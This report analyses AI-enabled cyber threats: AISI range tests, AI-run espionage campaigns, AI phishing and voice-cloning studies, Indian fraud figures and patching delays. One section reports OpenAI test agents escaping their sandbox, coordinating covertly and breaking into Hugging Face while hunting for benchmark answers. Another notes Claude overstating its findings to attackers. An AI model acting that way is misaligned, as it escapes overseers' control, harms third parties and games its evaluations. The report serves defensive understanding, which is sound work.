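AI models get further through a cyber attack when they have a larger computing budget. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the researchers multiplied the budget by the same factor, the models advanced by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker who can use more computing power than AISI did should therefore expect to get further.

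AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Neither network had security staff or defensive software, and the agents faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The Last Ones also included a route deliberately built in for the attacker to find. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

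### Zero Energy and other harder tests

AISI then spent five months building a more secure network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two such models had solved it.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company with three separate Windows networks, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection (software on each machine that looks for malicious activity). The security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. AISI did not plant a route through the network. The agents had no login credentials and had to obtain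 the stored, scrambled form of the research network's administrator password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* lists it among the models that nearly complete The Last Ones. These results show that an agent given only a goal can repeatedly compromise a hardened network. They do not prove near-perfect reliability, since a model with an 80% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row about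 7% of the time.

Several conditions helped the agents. The endpoint protection worked automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they worked badly on the simulated machines. A router misconfiguration also let the agents pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first compromising the outer ones. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards.

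On the other hand, the network was tidier than most and had no outdated equipment. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that the results did not prove AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

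In September the consulting firm Booz Allen published a test of 18 models on an Active Directory network with intrusion-detection sensors. It scored the models on evidence in the network's logs, so a model could not raise its score by exaggerating its success. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with an employee's stolen credential. It was also the only model to break in without one. The sensors recorded the attacks, but The Next Web mentions no security team trying to stop them.

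In Booz Allen's test, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th of 18 models on its own but rivalled Mythos when it had a harness, the software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. Rankings of models without a harness may therefore underestimate what an attacker can do with a cheaper model. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, since it released a product for defending against autonomous attacks alongside the test.

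Staying hidden remains harder for the models than breaking in. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks that required it to evade detection. Its predecessor scored 94% and 51%, so evasion had hardly improved.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. It called the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

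The attackers had built a framework that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped the networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, collected credentials, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data. It mostly used standard open-source security tools.

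People chose the targets and approved each major transition, from reconnaissance to exploitation, from stealing credentials to using them, and from finding data to taking it. In one sequence, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploit. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second.

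That percentage measures the share of work done during the attack, so it leaves out the framework, which people built. The few minutes people spent on approvals also counted for little in the estimate, though the attack would have stopped without them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. In *Agentic AI and Cyber Espionage*, published by a defence think tank in New Delhi, Gowri (2026) takes these fabrications as a sign that AI is not yet mature enough to operate without human intervention.

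Only Anthropic established what happened, and it could see only what passed through Claude. Its report does not name the victims or include technical indicators, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could compare with their own logs. Outsiders therefore have little evidence to check the 80 to 90% estimate against.

### Two cases from 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic did publish such indicators. One case involves a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation.

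The group used AI at every stage. Under its direction, AI agents gathered information on targets, set up phishing sites, ran commands on victims' systems, harvested credentials and moved through networks. The agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. People chose the targets and otherwise mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

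Part of this account has outside support, since Microsoft had described in July how the group redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malicious sites. Anthropic is the only source for how much of the work Claude did. It found no use of its Mythos models in any of the intrusions in the report, so these attackers succeeded with weaker models than the one that had alarmed India's finance ministry.

The other case had no human attacker. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's servers, obtained higher privileges, collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible.

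The intruder was a set of agents with reduced safeguards that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped their isolated test environment through a service for installing software. They shared discoveries on an improvised message board, divided the work and looked for the benchmark's answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials publicly exposed online. By 12 July, the agents had exploited two zero-days and gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

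People had set up the test and loosened the restrictions, but nobody directed the attack. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the forensic summary, which interprets the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. However, OpenAI found that most agents already had the correct answers, and that days of further intrusion did not improve their scores. These agents wrongly believed that the grading system would also check how they had obtained the answers.

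This is the best documented of the three attacks, because both the victim and the company that ran the agents investigated it. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its findings, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the models' behaviour independently. The incident shows that AI agents can carry an intrusion through every stage against a real company with working security monitoring. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring caught the agents only after they had spread. The case is weaker evidence of what criminals can do, because the main model was unreleased and the agents used an exceptional amount of computing power.

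### Novices and skilled attackers

CERT-In warned that frontier AI could lower the barrier to entry for malicious actors. This could mean that novices can do what only experts could do before, or that people with some skill can do more.

Anthropic favours the first reading. Its September 2026 report states that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks, and cites a politically motivated hacker and several profit-seeking individuals who each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Some criminals gave the AI a general goal and often did not understand the networks they had entered. One such intrusion went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anyone can also download attack frameworks that provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build for itself.

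But the people in these cases were rarely beginners. The report describes a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations and used AI to look for zero-days around the clock. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and communications engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), an earlier report with the same title, gives a clearer example of a novice: a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling AI-generated ransomware. The buyers still had to get the ransomware into a victim's network.

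*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to prepare for intrusions by developing attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving around inside a network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and more people of low or moderate skill were using AI in live operations. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. These results give only limited support to the idea that AI lowers the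 barrier to attacks, because the score measures how worrying the AI's involvement was, and a novice and an expert can make equally worrying requests and get very different results.

The tests on simulated networks suggest instead that the barrier could fall quickly. In Zero Energy the agents needed no expert guidance once they had a goal. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a novice would still have to find a capable model without safeguards and get it into a position to attack. Models that anyone can download and modify could remove the first obstacle. In July AISI found that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading restricted models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

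The US Congressional Research Service, as cited by Gowri, observes that AI agents reduce the work for sophisticated state attackers and "potentially" expand what groups with fewer resources can do. The documented attacks support this. Experienced groups have run larger campaigns with less human effort, and people with some training have done work that once took a team. None of the attacks shows a complete beginner taking over a well-defended company from start to finish.

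## How AI scales phishing, impersonation and deepfake fraud

An attacker who cannot break into a system can try to persuade someone to hand over a password or send money. CERT-In warns about two such methods, multilingual phishing and impersonation. According to Shrivastava, the warning also covers fake websites and AI-generated voices and videos.

### From a public profile to a payment

A tailored scam usually starts with facts about the target. The fraudster uses them to write a message in the target's language, may add a cloned voice or face, keeps the conversation going until the victim pays, and then moves the money out of reach.

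AI has made it very cheap to research phishing targets. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool the researchers built for spear phishing, or phishing tailored to one person. An AI agent searched the web for each target, usually stopped after two to five sources, and wrote a profile. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they spent about 23 minutes per person on research and another 10 writing the email. The tool did both for about four cents.

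A model needs little material to write a targeted phishing email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used the public Instagram posts of 200 people and found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough, since later posts added little. The emails typically contained only one or two real details about the target, such as a hobby or a recent trip, and the model invented most of the rest.

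Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* that clumsy language used to give many scammers away. A fraudster who speaks only Hindi can now use AI to write a fluent message in Tamil or Bengali at no extra cost.

Cloning a voice takes only a short recording of the person, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026). Criminals have imitated faces too. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) mentions a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

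Phone scams used to require a person to hold the conversation on every call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes ViKing, an earlier system that connects a language model to a speech generator and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing got people to reveal sensitive information at "substantial rates".

AI helps fraudsters least with moving the stolen money. For that they need mule accounts, which are bank accounts in other people's names that receive the funds and pass them on. A language model cannot supply these accounts, and banks can block them. News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026) reports that Indian authorities shared details of more than 2.7 million mule accounts with banks and other institutions, which declined transactions worth ₹95 billion.

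### Why cheap messages change who gets attacked

A fraudster's expected gain from one message is the success rate times the average amount stolen per success, minus the cost of the message. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of messages succeed and each success brings in ₹20,000. Each message earns ₹200 on average before costs. If a message costs ₹500 in working time, the fraudster loses ₹300 on average. If AI reduces the cost to ₹5, the fraudster gains ₹195.

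To break even, a fraudster must take from each victim at least the cost of a message divided by its success rate, which is ₹50,000 for the message written by hand and ₹500 for the one written by AI. A fraudster who writes by hand therefore needs fairly wealthy victims, but one who uses AI can profit from almost anyone with a bank account.

This leaves out the work that follows a reply. Suppose also that 10% of recipients answer and that a human scammer spends ₹300 worth of time on each, adding ₹30 to the average cost of a message. The gain per message falls from ₹195 to ₹165 if victims lose ₹20,000, but for poorer victims who lose ₹2,000, a gain of ₹15 becomes a loss of ₹15. Poorer victims could become worth attacking if scammers automated the conversation as well as the first message.

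Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation using estimates from real data. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate they borrowed from legitimate marketing. For a fraudster who could otherwise earn an average Russian wage, AI-written spear phishing made a profit of about $95 an hour, while emails tailored by a human expert lost $2 an hour. Building the tool would cost about $16,000, so the fraudster would have to target about 10,200 people to break even.

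The calculation assumes that 54% of recipients click, as they did in the team's experiment. At the 10% click rate found in a much larger experiment, the break-even point rises to about 90,000 people. A criminal group with a long list of addresses could still target that many. The researchers also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes their profit estimates too high.

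### AI-written and human-written phishing compared

*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on 112 volunteers, in which phishing emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules got far more clicks than those written by GPT-4. In a test later that year, on 101 volunteers recruited around universities, emails from an automated AI tool did as well as those written by people.

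People outperformed AI again in a much larger experiment. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university. Their system searched the web for information linked to an email address, read the first five results, summarised them and wrote an email based on the summary. A senior researcher wrote another 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

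| Test | Ordinary phishing | Written by AI | Written by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 112 volunteers | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 101 volunteers | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Small open models, 7,741 employees | about 4% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

*Share of recipients who clicked the link.*

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The AI also wrote a separate email for each person, while the human experts sent one email to their whole group. The volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

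The German experiment is more realistic, but it still differed from a real attack in two ways. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced the number of clicks. On the other hand, it had set its spam filter to let the emails through, and the filter would have blocked some of a real attacker's emails.

In that experiment, AI did not make ordinary mass phishing more effective. 3.7% of recipients clicked on a generic email written by AI, compared with 4.1% for one written by a person. Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation, by contrast, almost tripled the click rate. The true effect may be smaller, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the researchers had found nothing online. About 600 recipients of generic emails did have a public profile, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the group.

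The human expert's higher success rate would take a lot of work to repeat. At seven minutes per email and a 24.2% click rate, each click took about 29 minutes. The AI emails cost about $150 in total and produced 330 clicks, or 45 cents per click.

Bethany and colleagues tested phishing emails on about 9,000 employees of an American university. The emails seemed to come from inside the organisation, as they would if an attacker had taken over a colleague's account. Messages written by a language model worked as well as those written by communications professionals, and better when they referred to current events.

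More personal detail generally makes a phishing email more convincing, but only if the detail is correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge emails containing four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. Each additional level raised the odds that a participant would intend to click by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew that all the emails were phishing, so their answers show what they found convincing but cannot predict how often they would click at work.

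All these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. The expert's lead in the German study probably reflects the small models the researchers chose more than what AI can do in December 2026.

### Whether people can recognise a cloned voice or face

In the largest listening study so far, Müller and Choong collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on English recordings from 138 speech systems. The listeners recognised 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine recordings, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are easy for a fraudster to obtain.

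Other results vary widely. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners spotted 73% of fakes. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews the research and reports a large share of results between 60% and 80%. Two small studies from 2026 found worse performance. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 participants marked the passages they thought were synthetic and did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Bhatti and colleagues used scripts from scam calls, and their 22 participants were right only 37.5% of the time. That study used only two synthetic and two human voices, so peculiarities of those voices could explain much of the result.

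Most of these studies examine how well fake recordings can be detected, but a victim is more likely to wonder whether the caller is really their son or their manager. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* cites an experiment with clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners judged the clone and the original to be the same person in about 80% of trials. The same listeners identified AI-generated recordings only about 60% of the time.

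People in these experiments also know that some of the voices are fake. *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) describes a study that played synthetic voice messages to people who believed they were testing how easy the messages were to use, and none of them reacted to the deception.

Listening more suspiciously would not solve the problem, because people also mistake genuine calls for fakes. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a deepfake, again an invented figure, and a listener performs as in the study by Müller and Choong. The listener would have a 71% chance of catching the fake but would also wrongly suspect about 359 of the 999 genuine calls. Müller and Choong found that people have become more suspicious of real speech since 2021, when listeners recognised 72.7% of genuine recordings. Part of the change may be due to the recordings, because the later study used some newer collections. Their detection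 software was right 94.5% of the time, but only 83.7% for one common type of modern speech generator, and such software often fails on generators that are new to it.

There is less evidence on faces. Müller and Choong cite a review of 56 studies in which average detection accuracy was 55.5% across all kinds of deepfakes and 62% for audio, though the audio figure is based on only eight results. Such studies mostly use recordings, whereas a live video call gives the victim more chances to notice a mistake but also puts them under more pressure.

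None of the phishing or listening experiments described here used an Indian language. Mai and colleagues tested English and Mandarin and found no difference between them. The review of listening studies mentions research in which native speakers were better at spotting clones in their own language, but Müller and Choong found no significant advantage for native English speakers. *Detection of AI Synthesized Hindi Speech* (Bhatia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) tested whether software, not people, could recognise synthetic speech. CERT-In's claim about multilingual phishing is plausible because the models write many languages fluently, but none of these studies measured how well such messages work on Indian recipients.

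### What the Indian fraud figures show

Millennium Post gives the official numbers of financial fraud complaints and the sums involved. The averages in the last column follow from them.

| Year | Complaints | Amount (₹ billion) | Average per complaint (₹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 262,000 | 5.5 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 694,000 | 22.9 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | 74.7 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 1,918,000 | 228.5 | 119,000 |
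| 2025 | 2,402,000 | 225.0 | 94,000 |

These totals do not separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. The Press Information Bureau named AI-driven scams among the rising threats in its account of CERT-In's work in 2025 but did not count them. The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), part of the Home Ministry, already treats deepfakes as a category in its scam handbook, which has a page on them. But even a separate category in the totals would miss many cases, because victims may not know whether a caller's voice was synthetic.

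Losses rose most in 2024, when they tripled, long before the models that prompted CERT-In's advisory. Older AI tools may have contributed, but so may the growth of digital payments and a greater willingness to report fraud. In 2025 complaints rose by 25% while the total loss fell slightly. This is consistent with fraudsters turning to poorer victims, but one year of data is not enough to establish it.

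The averages also depend on what the government counts. The Week's *Citizens lost over Rs 22 845 crore to cyber criminals in 2024* (2025) reports almost the same loss for that year but 3.6 million incidents, which would reduce the average to about ₹63,000. Losses are much smaller for fraud through UPI, India's instant payment system, averaging about ₹8,100 across 1.34 million incidents in the financial year 2023–24, according to a reply in the Parliament of India.

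### The advice to individuals

CERT-In's advice to verify urgent calls and messages about money is the best protection against deepfakes, because it works however good the imitation is. Someone who gets a call that seems to come from a relative in trouble should hang up and ring the relative's usual number before sending any money. The check fails if the victim uses a number the caller supplied, or replies to an email from a colleague whose account the attacker controls. Fraudsters also try to prevent the check by creating urgency. Bethany and colleagues questioned 34 employees who had entered data on the researchers' test pages, and found that the main reasons for doing so were the sender's identity, the apparent relevance of the message and a sense of urgency.

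If a victim types a password into a fake website, having a unique password for each account limits the attacker to that one account, and MFA should stop the attacker from using even that one. Neither helps if the victim reads the login code to a caller or makes the fraudulent payment themselves.

Software updates protect people who click on a malicious link if the attacker is using a flaw that already has a patch. The advice to avoid unverified downloads addresses fraudulent apps, which need no software flaw if the victim installs them and grants them access to messages or the screen. The Free Press Journal (2026) reported that I4C had blocked 3,718 apps, including fraudulent loan apps, by the end of June 2026. Blocking helps only with apps the authorities have already identified.

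CERT-In also advised people to avoid public Wi-Fi for sensitive activities or to use a VPN, which encrypts traffic between the device and the VPN provider. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns Indian Firms And Individuals Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) mentions this advice specifically for transactions. Following this advice protects against someone who controls or watches the network, like the Russian group that redirected hotel guests to malicious sites, but not against fraudulent phone calls, so it is a minor measure against scams.

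The April advisory offers less against the first step, gathering facts. It recommends reviewing privacy settings, and an October 2025 booklet (CERT-In, 2025) goes further, advising people to limit what they post about their location and personal lives. The German experiment suggests that removing only some of this information may not help. Employees with a small or medium amount of information online clicked on about 12% of the personalised emails, roughly twice the rate of those with the most. The attack could be personalised for everyone except employees with no public information.

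The same booklet tells readers to look for HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers often mark with a padlock. This is poor protection against fake websites because fraudsters can set up encrypted connections too. Francia and colleagues warn that padlocks can create a false sense of legitimacy.

The booklet tells victims who have lost money to call the 1930 helpline immediately. Shrivastava's detailed account of the April advice does not mention this step. The helpline is part of a national reporting system meant to stop the money before fraudsters can withdraw it. Outlook Money (2026) reports that the system had saved more than ₹111 billion by the end of June 2026. Reported losses from 2021 to 2025 alone were about ₹556 billion, so the system has saved at most about a fifth of reported losses.

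### Trials of anti-phishing training

CERT-In also urged employers to train their staff. A common method is embedded training, in which employers send simulated phishing emails and show teaching material to anyone who clicks. Lain and colleagues (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this for 15 months on more than 14,000 employees of one company. They found that the training, as companies commonly run it, was ineffective and could have negative side effects. A later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), notes that earlier studies contradict one another and that in some, employees did better without training. It found that embedded training could cause misunderstandings and make employees overconfident. Overconfidence is possible, since 93% of the workers in Francia and colleagues' survey were already somewhat or very confident that they could detect phishing.

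Supporters of training can reply that these trials tested one method of delivering it, and Lain and colleagues say that nobody yet knows the most effective way. At the German university, 4.1% of staff clicked on an ordinary phishing email, compared with 5.3% and 7.0% in two exercises the year before. Czybik and colleagues think growing awareness may be one reason for the lower rate, but they also mention holidays and unused accounts, and there was no untrained group for comparison. Personalised emails still succeeded much more often than ordinary ones, so the researchers want training to include personalised examples. Francia and colleagues' results also suggest teaching people to ask whether a request fits their normal work, rather than to look for bad grammar.

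Practice with immediate feedback makes people only slightly better at recognising deepfake voices. Listeners in Müller and Choong's study were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, with no further improvement after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker listeners giving up. Mai and colleagues found that hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand also helped only slightly.

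Employers have alternatives with better evidence. In the 15-month trial, warnings on suspicious emails reduced the number of people who fell for them, and employees who reported suspicious messages helped the company detect attacks. AI can also help detect phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be up to 15%, which would be far too high for an office inbox.

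## Patching critical flaws within 24 hours

The most demanding instruction in CERT-In's April advisory is for organisations to treat every newly disclosed critical flaw in common software as exploitable within hours and to install critical patches within 24 hours of release. The deadline is short because an AI model can turn a patch into a working exploit in under a day, as Anthropic's tests had shown.

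Unpatched software was a leading way into company networks even before these models appeared. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises Verizon's latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR), which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. For the first time in the study's 19 years, attackers got in more often by exploiting vulnerabilities than by using stolen credentials.

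### One patch, from release to verification

Suppose the online shop with the outdated PHP version now has 40 web servers, and PHP's maintainers release the patch at 6 p.m. on a Friday. Someone at the shop first has to see the announcement and decide that it matters. If the staff read security notices only during office hours, they won't see it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours after the release and past the 24-hour deadline.

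The next step is to check which servers run a vulnerable version and which of those face the internet. Duncan argues in *Three Days to Patch* that many organisations get stuck here because they have no complete and current list of their own systems. Duncan's employer, the security company Searchlight Cyber, sells a product that makes such lists, but the problem is real. PHP may also be hidden inside a product that the shop bought. CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026), issued in June, therefore ask software and hardware makers to give Indian customers a bill of materials, which lists a product's components.

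The shop then installs the patch on a test copy of its website and checks that customers can still log in and pay. A manager has to approve the change, since a failed update could stop sales. The technicians then install the patch on the live servers in groups and restart PHP on each one. Finally, they scan all 40 servers again, because an installation may have failed or a server may still be running the old version in memory. On 25 May, CERT-In followed the advisory with its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). The Blueprint lists rescanning, penetration testing and configuration checks for this last step.

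The hours below are invented, but they show how two teams with the same servers can end up a week apart.

| Step | Team on call at all hours | Team working office hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and judging the alert | 1 | 63 |
| Inventory check | 1 | 8 |
| Testing | 6 | 24 |
| Approval | 1 | 48 |
| Rollout | 8 | 24 |
| Verification | 3 | 8 |
| Total hours | 20 | 175 |

The slower team needs 155 more hours, and it spends 109 of them waiting for someone to read the alert or approve the change. A firm can save that time with an on-call rota and a rule that lets one named person approve emergency patches by phone. Testing and rollout are harder to shorten safely.

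### The exposure window

A server is exposed from when attackers have a working exploit until the firm installs the patch. If both times are measured from the patch's release, the length of exposure is the time to patch minus the time to the first working exploit, or zero if the firm patches first.

| First exploit | Patched after 30 days | Patched after 24 hours | Patched after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
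| 6 hours after the patch | 714 hours | 18 hours | 6 hours |
| One week before the patch | 888 hours | 192 hours | 180 hours |
| 80 days after the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from cutting patching time from 30 days to 24 hours. Suppose attackers with an exploit have a 0.5% chance per hour of breaking into any given unpatched server, again an invented figure. If they get the exploit at hour 6, their chance of breaking in is about 97% when the firm patches after 30 days, 9% after 24 hours and 3% after 12 hours.

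If attackers had the exploit a week before the patch, even a firm that meets the 24-hour deadline has been exposed for eight days. Patching does not remove an intruder who is already inside, so the firm must also search its logs for signs of a break-in.

### How soon attackers use new flaws

Published figures for time to exploit seem to contradict one another, largely because companies measure from different events. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures from the patch's release. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates the mean for 2025 at −7 days, meaning the average attack began a week before the patch. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026).

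VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures the delay before exploitation from the date a flaw's record appears in CVE, the public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first emerged in the first half of 2026, with a median delay of 80 days. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* measures the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first observed exploitation.

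| Publisher | Clock starts at | Measure | Latest figure | Previous figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | release of the patch | mean | −7 days (2025) | −1 day (2024) |
| VulnCheck | publication of the CVE record | median | 80 days (first half of 2026) | 120 days (2025) |
| Flashpoint | disclosure | mean | 44 days (2025) | 115 days (2024) |

Mandiant's mean does not describe a typical flaw. If attackers first exploited nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, even though most of the attacks came after the patch. Flashpoint's mean fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, part of that fall is due to attackers having had less time to exploit the newer flaws.

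The full distribution is more useful than any average. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the number of flaws in each period, and these shares are calculated from those counts.

| First known exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
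| More than a year after | 36% | 30% |

If each patch comes out the day its flaw is published, a firm that installs everything within 24 hours would be ahead of the first known attack on about 77% of the 2026 flaws, compared with about 61% for a firm that takes a month. Patching in a day rather than a month therefore puts a firm ahead of the first known attack on about 15% more of the exploited flaws. For the remaining 23%, even a day is too slow. These shares probably understate the value of speed, because the first known attack may come well after the first real one. The flaws that attackers rush to use may also be the most damaging.

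CERT-In's assumption that a new critical flaw is exploitable within hours is sensible for planning but wrong about the average flaw. Attackers never use most flaws, and they often take months to start using the rest.

Fast patching also helps after a zero-day attack, because other attackers usually follow the first. Help Net Security's article on Mandiant describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a system for sharing documents. At least two groups exploited it before a patch existed, and three more did so after Microsoft released patches in late July. A firm that patched on the day of release could still have kept out the later groups.

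There is little sign so far that AI has caused the acceleration. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Mandiant attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025. Evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, so the 2026 figure may still rise.

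### How long organisations take to patch

Most organisations take far longer than 24 hours to patch critical flaws. The DBIR examined how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, the American cyber agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that the organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations fixed, since a median for all of them can't be calculated when fewer than half are fixed.

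Even well-run organisations leave 60 to 70% of known exploited flaws open after a week, according to CISO Platform's summary of the DBIR. A survey by the software company Automox, which the Cloud Security Alliance cites, found that half of organisations take five days or more to patch or cannot say how long they take.

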